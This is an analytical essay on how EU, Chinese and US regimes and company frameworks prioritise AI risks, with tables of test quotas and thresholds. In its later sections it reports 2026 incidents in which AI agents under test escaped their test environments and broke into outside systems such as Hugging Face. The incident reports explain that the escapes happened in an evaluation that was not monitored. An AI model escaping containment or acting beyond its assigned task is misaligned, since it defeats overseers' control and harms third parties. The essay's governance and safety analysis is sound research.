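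The paper's most convincing example is the March draft's requirement that companies use outside evaluators. The paper points out that few people are qualified to assess a model's systemic risks. If only a handful of biosecurity experts can judge a dangerous model, requiring them to review every routine release leaves them less time for the dangerous ones. The paper proposed encouraging outside evaluation when a model poses additional risks, the company lacks expertise, and qualified assessors are available. The final code keeps the requirement but allows exceptions that a company must justify.

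The paper also objected to a report on a model's likely capabilities and risks that companies would have had to submit four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model. Training would often have been unfinished by then, and the company would have had little evidence to report. Early forecasts can still help a company prepare safeguards, but staff who have to write a formal report too soon may have to rewrite most of it.

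The paper also asked the chairs to remove the duty to report near misses, so that companies could concentrate on confirmed incidents. This request is harder to defend, because a near miss provides evidence about which risks are decisive without the harm of an actual incident. The near miss at Davis-Besse could have given the operators at Three Mile Island such evidence. The final code mainly requires companies to report serious incidents, but they must also consider near misses when they identify risks and decide whether to update an assessment.

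### Whether manipulation belongs on the list

The industry paper proposed moving harmful manipulation off the required list and making it a factor that companies would be encouraged to consider. It gave three reasons. Manipulation, broadly understood, is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. It depends heavily on how a company builds the model into a product, so it is hard to measure in the model alone. And the Act already prohibits AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques.

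Measuring whether a model can change voters' minds is harder than checking whether it writes working attack code, because a message's effect depends on the voter, the messenger and what else the voter has read. The legal prohibition is a weaker reason than this measurement problem. Someone who runs a covert influence campaign already intends to break the rules, and the assessment is meant to find out how much the model would help such a person. As for advanced capabilities, a model that can hold a long, personal conversation with each of a million people may pose a danger that an older model did not.

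The chairs kept manipulation among the four specified risks but narrowed it to the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers. This narrower definition excludes most ordinary advertising and makes the risk somewhat easier to test, though it is probably still the hardest of the four.

### What a longer list would cost

Under the final code, a company does five kinds of work on each risk it identifies: background research, testing, modelling, estimation and monitoring. The four specified risks therefore require 20 pieces of work. If the company also found that all of the dozen or so example risks were systemic, the total would be about 80. If it divided a fixed number of hours equally among them, the specified risks would receive a quarter of the hours.

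That calculation exaggerates the problem because it assumes equal effort on every risk and a fixed budget. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and a company need not repeat an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. The chairs assumed that only a small number of companies would fall under these rules, and most of those companies are very large. They can hire a specialist in discrimination without taking a virologist away from biological risks, and neither specialist could do much of the other's work.

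Some resources are harder to expand, such as the time between the end of training and a planned launch, the computers that run the tests and the attention of the executives who make the final decision. As in the opening section's worked example, a long list would do harm mainly if hours were scarce, as they may be for a safety team with a few weeks to test a new model. The industry paper would have been more persuasive if it had shown that assessing the optional risks took these resources away from other risks.

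Measure 8.2 of the code requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to risk management, in amounts appropriate to the risks. This addresses resource dilution more directly than a shorter checklist would, because a company that fears it is doing too little biosecurity work can pay for more. But "appropriate" is vague, and the European Commission has so far given more attention to other parts of the commitment. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on who is responsible for each task, which the Commission thought most needed clarification. It gives a detailed checklist for the duty to assign responsibilities, but only priorities for the duty on resources.

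### How much depth each kind of risk receives

The formal difference between specified and other systemic risks is smaller than the dispute might suggest. For every specified risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For example, a model might enter a higher tier when it can guide a novice through every stage of making a toxin. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The rest of the analysis is the same, so if a risk to mental health remains after screening, the company should still test for it, develop scenarios and estimate the risk.

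In practice, the gap could be much wider. Measurable tiers give staff a clear question to answer, and the specified risks are certain to be on next year's list, so a company has good reason to invest in tests for them. A company that develops no tests for mental health will also have less evidence that the risk is systemic, which makes it easier to drop that risk next time.

Public documents provide little evidence of whether this happens. The AI Office receives a company's full report, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI outlined how its safety work fits the code. This outline is OpenAI's description of its own compliance, so it is evidence only about paperwork.

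Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of how deeply these reports cover specified risks and other risks. The AI Office could make one from the full reports by recording, for each risk, how many tests the company ran, how many used outside evaluators, and whether any result changed the decision to release. The number of tests would be only indirect evidence of attention, but a changed decision would show that the company had acted on the results.

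### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers as security breaches by OpenAI and Anthropic models were coming to light. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

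The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, as enforcement began, the Commission's description of the duty named the four specified risks and added threats to fundamental rights. Critics of the March draft could take some encouragement from this addition, although the description does not specify how thoroughly a company must look for such threats.

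The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set, about copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies.

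These requests concern documents and procedures. An answer can show that a company has a process for finding risks, but a regulator would have to test the model or question the staff to learn how well the process works. Uuk reports that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers made this point in an open letter in November. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A month earlier, Uuk (2026) had noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* criticism of the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it. A regulator short of staff, like any other assessor, has to choose what to examine. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable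 models.

The Commission also seems to be focusing its technical work on a familiar danger. ITPro reports that it has chosen a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to model cyberattack risks and develop tests for them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She warned of biological weapons as a more serious future danger. This ranking is reasonable after a summer of AI hacking incidents, but the nuclear industry found that relying on recent events to predict the next disaster is risky.

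The AI Office has also begun to interpret the code's looser provisions. At a meeting with signatories in July, it explained that evidence of how people use a model can inform the risk assessment after release. It also restricted the clauses that let a company count only the risk its model adds to what is already available. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that companies may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and if they meet strict evidence requirements. Without that limit, every company could call its own model acceptable because its competitors had released something similar.

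### Incidents during testing

The summer's incidents are the closest thing to evidence about outcomes. The hazards involved seem to have been on the list, since loss of control and cyber offence were both among the four specified risks. The incidents do not show that the list failed, because the companies' full assessments are not public and nobody knows what would have happened without the code.

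The gap may have been in the timing of the assessments. Samwald and colleagues require a full assessment before a company places a model on the market, and allow lighter tests at chosen points during development. The agents did their damage while the companies were still testing them. Much of the code's description of cyber offence also concerns people using a model to attack others, and an assessor who read it that way could overlook an attack that the model starts itself during a test. The entry on loss of control fits such an attack better. A list organised by hazard can therefore include the right hazards but still draw attention away from the stage when one of them is most dangerous.

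It is unclear how far the law applies at that stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the incidents had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act contains exemptions for research, but under the code, companies should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

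The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions about changed practices and monitoring come closer than a request for documents to examining whether the companies pay attention to decisive risks, because a company that has changed its tests has at least reconsidered what they should cover.

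Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though it could delay the decision until January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view, companies will have to treat their own test environments as places where the specified risks can occur. The reported questions do not cover the disputed optional risks, so the proceedings may not settle how the Commission would treat a company that briefly considered discrimination or mental health and decided neither was systemic.

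## China's required safety tests before a generative AI service opens

Chinese authorities specify how many test questions a company should prepare on each subject and what share of the answers must be free of listed risks, whereas the EU code lets each company set its own standard of acceptable risk. Few must-consider lists are as precise as China's, and readers can use its figures to calculate how it divides testing effort among hazards.

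### Who must pass and what regulators see

The assessment applies to generative AI services open to the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any popular chatbot. It does not apply to tools that a company builds only for its own staff. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023.

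National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, first set out the detailed requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025, 2025), took effect in November 2025.

A company preparing to launch a chatbot can assess it in-house or hire an outside agency. Under the 2024 document, the assessor marks every provision on training data, the model, safety measures and test questions as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and must give evidence for each "conforms". If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the safety assessment and its legal section.

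Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the think tank Carnegie, described the process in a mid-2026 ChinaTalk podcast interview, *China's Mythos Moment*. Companies submit their test results to the CAC and also give it accounts and a programming interface so that officials can query the model themselves. In 2023, some companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the first approvals, which were essentially licences. Sheehan says the process has since become more like registration, though it still takes a lot of staff time.

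### How the required questions divide

Both versions of the standard list the same 31 risks in five classes. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Class of risk | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the class | Share of all the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 | 35% |
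| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | 9% |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | 12% |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 | 4% |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 | 100% |

The minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. The first class could therefore make up from 20% to about 64% of the smallest permitted bank.

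That class is less purely political than its title suggests. Three of its eight risks clearly concern the state: incitement to subvert it, harm to its security or image, and separatism. The others are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits. At the required minimums, the three state risks get 150 questions in total, a third as many as discrimination.

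These numbers partly reflect how finely the drafters divided each subject. Discrimination by age and discrimination by occupation each require at least 50 questions, while terrorism and extremism share 50. If the drafters had combined all nine kinds of discrimination under one heading, the minimum for that class would have fallen from 450 to 50. Giving every heading the same quota is therefore an unreliable way to direct attention to the largest hazards.

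Other parts of the standard give the first class more weight. Companies also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering content. It includes at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first class and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three classes have no such minimum.

The quotas are also less binding than they look. The 2024 document says a company "shall" cover all 31 risks but "should" have the stated number of questions, and TC260 specifies that "should" provisions do not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard puts both the list of risks and the quotas in appendices labelled "for reference", and the T in its number marks it as a recommended standard. A company that wants a smooth approval still has good reason to meet the quotas, because one stated purpose of the standard is to support the filing process. There appears to be no public data on how many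 companies exceed the minimums or fall short of them.

### What the pass marks allow

The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Human graders and automated tools check the answers separately.

A second test concerns refusals. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering at minimum the 17 risks in the first two classes, and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. It draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question.

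All these marks apply to the sample as a whole, so a model can do very badly on one subject and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism and extremism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a prohibited answer to every one would lose only 2.5 percentage points. If the bank has the minimum of 100 questions on commercial violations, a model could fail every one in the sample and lose about five points. A subject with 20 of the 500 refusal questions would supply about 12 of the 300 in the sample, which is fewer than the 15 mistakes the model is allowed.

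Good answers on minor subjects thus make up for bad answers on a decisive risk, much as irrelevant facts lowered auditors' estimates of fraud. A separate pass mark for each severe hazard would solve this, but a reliable one would need more than ten or twenty questions per hazard. Regulators may also notice the bad answers when they question the model themselves.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

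None of the 31 risks expressly covers loss of control or help with weapons or cyberattacks, which are three of the EU code's four specified risks. Some headings could cover part of this gap. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent might count as endangering national security, as a danger to someone's health or as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A company could also use some of the 870 questions it can choose freely to test for help with weapons. But the fault-tree experiments suggest that people give too little weight to hazards that lack their own branch, even when the tree has a catch-all branch.

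Under the 2024 document's general provisions, companies had to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on risks such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. However, the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, and this passage was in chapter 4, so companies did not have to prepare questions on these hazards, reach a pass mark or report a result. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

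The standard has rules on computer security, such as checking the model for hidden backdoors and separating the system that trains it from the one that serves users. These rules mainly protect the model and its data from attackers and do not measure how much the model would help someone attack a hospital.

Loss of control would be hard to add to a question bank, because the questions test a model's written answers rather than its actions. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment might still answer all 2,000 questions perfectly.

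It is less clear that the required tests crowd out work on these hazards. If a grader needs two minutes per answer, 1,000 answers take about 33 hours, and another 100 on weapons would add just over three. Specialists would need longer to write good weapons questions, but because grading adds so little time, the gap looks more like an omission than a result of stretched resources. Sheehan's account partly supports the opposite view. He told ChinaTalk that the whole process takes many employee hours, and that the "overwhelming majority" of them go on political and social content. Sheehan is an informed outside expert, but he gave no count of hours and did not claim that companies would otherwise have spent them on weapons or hacking.

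### Newer frameworks and rules

TC260 also publishes a broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised each year since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0, from 2025, discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The state news agency Xinhua announced version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In its preface, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and calls for vigilance about self-improving AI in case the technology develops beyond human prediction and control. It has appendices on grading risks and managing AI agents.

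The framework does not bind companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, called it guidance, not mandatory law, in a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He added that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, so ignoring it could still be unwise. Unlike the question bank, however, the framework lets companies decide how many tests to run on each hazard.

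Rules on AI agents go somewhat further. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that the CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in May 2026, and that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. This duty to improve does not set a level that an agent must reach before release, but China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety that could set one.

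Regulators can also act without changing the list. Sheehan said that a CAC campaign on AI applications had made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. He expected officials to add cyber tests to the existing assessment before doing anything more elaborate. Already having an assessment they can add tests to gives them an advantage over a government that has to decide which agency is in charge after a dangerous model appears. But officials still have to recognise the hazard in time, and MiniMax's product was apparently already in use when they acted.

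### Tests of Chinese models

Passing the assessment is weak evidence of how a model handles a dangerous request, because the required questions need not include one about weapons or hacking. Outside tests provide some evidence, but it is incomplete.

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with openly malicious requests, using a common "jailbreak" (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test. DeepSeek offers a chatbot to the public in China and helped draft the 2025 standard, but it is unclear whether Chinese officials had tested this version. The Chinese refusal rule also covers only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, so a model could meet the 95% mark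 on those and still comply with jailbreak requests.

Chinese officials would dispute the tester's independence. Wang Lihong of the CAC said in September 2026 that some countries produce misleading test reports to discredit other countries' AI, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. An American agency has an interest in the comparison, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so researchers in other countries can repeat the test.

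The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Kimi K3, a model the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, to evaluate Xi Jinping and the Communist Party and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model avoided answering and suggested another topic, though it gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump. One would expect this if developers put most of their effort into political content, but a few questions cannot show that the required tests caused these responses.

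The Standard reports that researchers said in August that K3 had got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. This is evidence about containment, not about whether K3 refuses dangerous requests. The article does not mention whether K3 had passed the Chinese assessment, but the assessment's questions would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Decisive for whom

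One reply to the charge of omission is that expected harm depends on which harms an authority counts and how heavily it weighs them. Zou's *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* describes the 2023 Measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. A government that regards mass unrest as its gravest danger, and thinks a chatbot could help cause it, would see incitement as a decisive risk. By that measure, the drafters put a decisive risk at the top of the list, and a hazard that European or American officials consider decisive may not be decisive for them.

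This is a convincing account of what the drafters intended, but others need not accept their valuation. HRIC objects to treating departures from the Party's account of events as a security risk at all, and someone who agrees would regard many of the political questions as harmful, not just a waste of effort. The reply also does not explain why age discrimination gets as many questions as terrorism and extremism together.

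It has become weaker since the drafters wrote the list, because senior Chinese officials now name the missing hazards themselves. In September, Wang listed five main AI security challenges, including models that can find software vulnerabilities, models that escape their test environments, and misuse. Under misuse, he mentioned lower barriers to risky work in biology and genetics. The same month, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Chinese models with similar abilities would presumably pose a similar threat, but the 2025 standard has no test for it.

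Some of the standard's drafters may agree that it needs a test for dangerous capabilities. Several drafters' names also appear in the list of contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by Chinese and foreign experts that represents no country's official position. The report ranks criminal misuse, false information and threats to critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says the triggers of catastrophic risks are still poorly understood. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance.

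## Short lists of catastrophic risks in US law and company policy

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for dangerous capabilities against thresholds set in advance. Each company chose its own handful of hazards, far fewer than China's 31 risks. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have since written laws that require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety policy, and those laws also focus on a few catastrophes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training entered outside computer systems without permission, so we can compare the short lists with real events.

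### How OpenAI ranks hazards

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The company has promised to revise it, but no replacement seems to have appeared. The framework covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set this high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, which is an argument about resource dilution.

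A hazard must also meet five criteria to become a "tracked category", the top tier:

- Plausible: someone can describe a chain of causes leading from the model to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the dangerous capability.
- Severe: at least one credible scenario ends in severe harm as the framework defines it.
- Net new: people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
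- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Three hazards qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." For biological weapons, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development.

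Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for slower and deeper studies, such as laboratory experiments. The group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The second tier consists of five "research categories": long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), sandbagging (hiding ability during a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to studying these hazards and developing tests for them, but not to measuring each one at every release. The framework therefore resembles a tiered list, except that it does not guarantee a brief look at every item.

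The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, came out in December 2023 and ranked hazards differently.

| First version, 2023 | Current version, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological tracked; radiological and nuclear in the research tier |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and replication in the research tier |
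| Persuasion | Removed from the framework |
| A search for unknown hazards | No separate heading |

Requiring that a hazard be measurable can put a severe hazard in the lower tier because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons down partly because outsiders cannot fully study them without classified information. It also noted that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which is a better reason because it concerns the probability of harm. It moved long-range autonomy down because the threat models were not yet mature. That may be a sensible way to allocate tests, but it reflects how much the company knew about the hazard rather than how dangerous it was.

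### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI said it removed persuasion mainly because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of them needed societal solutions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI rewrote those behaviour rules, called the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and said that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A rule about how a model should behave is a weaker check than a tracked category, which requires the company to measure the model's capabilities before each release.

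The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from watching for the danger. Under the framework's first version, a model reached the Critical threshold if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He also reported that output from OpenAI's own o3 model described the company's argument as coherent but strategically unconvincing, and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

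OpenAI applied its criteria consistently, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can often answer it. But the fifth criterion favours sudden harms, and a slow harm can be just as large. The best defence of the criterion is that a slow harm gives governments and other companies time to respond, time they would not have after the release of an engineered virus. That defence fails if the victims of persuasion are the people who would have to respond. The EU code keeps a narrow form of manipulation on its required list, so informed people have reached opposite conclusions about the same hazard.

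Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had removed the heading for unknown hazards. OpenAI can still add a hazard once somebody identifies it, but he argued that the old heading was meant to make staff prepare for dangers they had not yet identified.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, which consist of a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The policy specifies what a risk report should contain and how outside reviewers examine it. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors.

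Anthropic introduced this structure when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It said it had learned about the old policy's shortcomings over more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic 2026). The February version had thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by a model with wide access to sensitive systems, and the automation of research. It had no threshold specifically for cyberattacks.

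Both companies therefore gave high priority to biological weapons and automated AI research. They differed on cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracked, and on sabotage. Anthropic set a threshold for sabotage, while OpenAI left related hazards in its research tier. The contents of a short list seem to depend a good deal on who writes it, since the two lists differed even though the companies' staff read much of the same research and build similar products.

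A company can correct its own list quickly. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July, while Canada's Parliament has left its twenty factors unchanged since 2019. But a company can also lower a standard just before it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders have to read each version closely to notice.

### What the state laws list

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it.

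The law contains two lists. One defines catastrophic risk, and the other sets out the topics that the published framework must cover.

| List in SB 53 | Contents |
|---|---|
| Hazards | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; a model evading the control of its developer or user |
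| Procedures | Use of recognised standards; thresholds for dangerous capabilities; measures to reduce risk; review before release or extensive internal use; outside assessment; updates to the framework; security of unreleased models; response to incidents; internal governance; risks from internal use |

The law also sets a minimum scale of harm. It covers only foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Most subjects on the EU and Chinese lists, such as discrimination and privacy, fall outside this definition.

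The two lists raise different concerns. The hazard list can cause omissions, because a company can lawfully ignore any danger that legislators leave off it. The ten procedures are about how the company finds, reduces and reviews the few dangers that the law covers. A longer list of procedures could improve work on a decisive risk as well as adding to the paperwork.

SB 53 leaves most of the content to the company, which sets its own thresholds and describes its own approach to each topic. A framework could therefore cover outside assessment with a weak promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, commits the company to independent evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and an evaluation is "available and feasible". However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties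 of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to limit what they promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original text used a different definition of serious harm, but after amendments in 2026 it follows California's scheme closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a narrow definition of catastrophic risk with a list of topics for the published framework.

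In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds of computing power. An attack that killed 200 people would be large enough for California's definition but well short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework's. Staff who used only the older document to choose which scenarios to study could miss a risk that the law covers.

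### Prespecified hazards or an open search

A company that has chosen its hazards in advance can build good tests for them, repeat those tests on every model, and prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI says in its framework that it now releases models more often, so it needs automated tests that staff can run quickly, with slower studies to check them. Experts who spend a year learning to measure how much a model could help with biological weapons will probably do it better than a team that draws up a new list of hazards for each release. This case for short lists is strongest where the hazard is familiar and the time before release is short.

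One reason for an open search is that the list is probably incomplete. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from other safety-critical industries. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, then maps who or what controls the system, what each controller can do, and what information it receives. For each action, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to act, acted when it should not, acted too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. The analyst then looks for circumstances that could cause each of the failures that would be dangerous.

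Suppose a company runs an AI agent in an isolated test environment, with a monitoring program and a staff member who can stop the test. She might fail to stop it because nobody had connected the monitor to that kind of test, or stop it too late because the alert reached her the next morning. The analyst can find both weaknesses without first predicting what the agent would do outside the test environment, so the method does not depend on a complete list of hazards.

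Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI system, listing unsafe actions and identifying causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends using the method alongside capability thresholds and model tests. The study did not compare teams with and without the method or count the accidents it prevented, so its evidence is limited to analysis on paper.

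An open search also takes more work. If a system has 15 control actions, the four questions produce 60 cases, and each case may have several causes. Somebody must still rank them to decide which deserve further analysis. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the analysis and reduce the burden on experts. That might help, but a company would then depend partly on AI models to find how AI models could escape its control.

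*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how little the companies searched for risks. It scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from among the twelve policies on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability threshold at which they would pause development, and a systematic way to identify unknown risks.

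These scores measure companies' written policies. A company may search for unknown hazards without describing the search, or describe one that nobody carries out. The total also depends on the choice of 65 criteria, and a high total could conceal a zero on the most important one, much as China's overall pass mark can conceal bad answers about terrorism. The missing search for unknown risks is more informative than the totals, because almost every company had this gap and it matches the complaint about OpenAI's rewrite.

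### The incidents of July to September 2026

The most serious known incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the agents involved were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target the company.

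OpenAI had listed this danger in its 2025 framework. Under cyberattacks, a tracked category, it warned that models able to get around the company's isolation or monitoring could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But the warning applies to a model that also has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had put in the research tier, below the tracked categories.

The framework also tied its protections to particular stages. A model that reached High on cyberattacks needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", and an evaluation does not clearly count as one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that no other tracked category triggered such safeguards. The framework also required security controls at High during development, and it allowed OpenAI to assess a model before release if forecasts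 suggested a severe risk. So staff had the authority to treat the test as dangerous, but the framework did not clearly require them to.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the attack, provides better evidence about attention. The company explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs because it considered them the highest-risk work. It had monitored some but not all of its other runs in which a model used tools, so an internal evaluation could go unmonitored. As at Three Mile Island, the accident began in an area that the people in charge had ranked as a lower risk.

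A check before release could not have prevented the attack, because the attack happened during the kind of test that informs a release decision. The framework contributed to the danger in one respect: to measure what a criminal could get from a model, it calls for testing a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. OpenAI says the models in the July evaluation had reduced safeguards for this reason. This is good practice for measurement, but it makes safety depend more on the barriers around the test.

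Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations also happened during cybersecurity tests. The company's February thresholds covered sabotage but not cyberattacks as such, so whether it had listed the hazard is debatable. Independent testing does not remove the problem either, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 reportedly got past a test environment's barriers at a British government institute.

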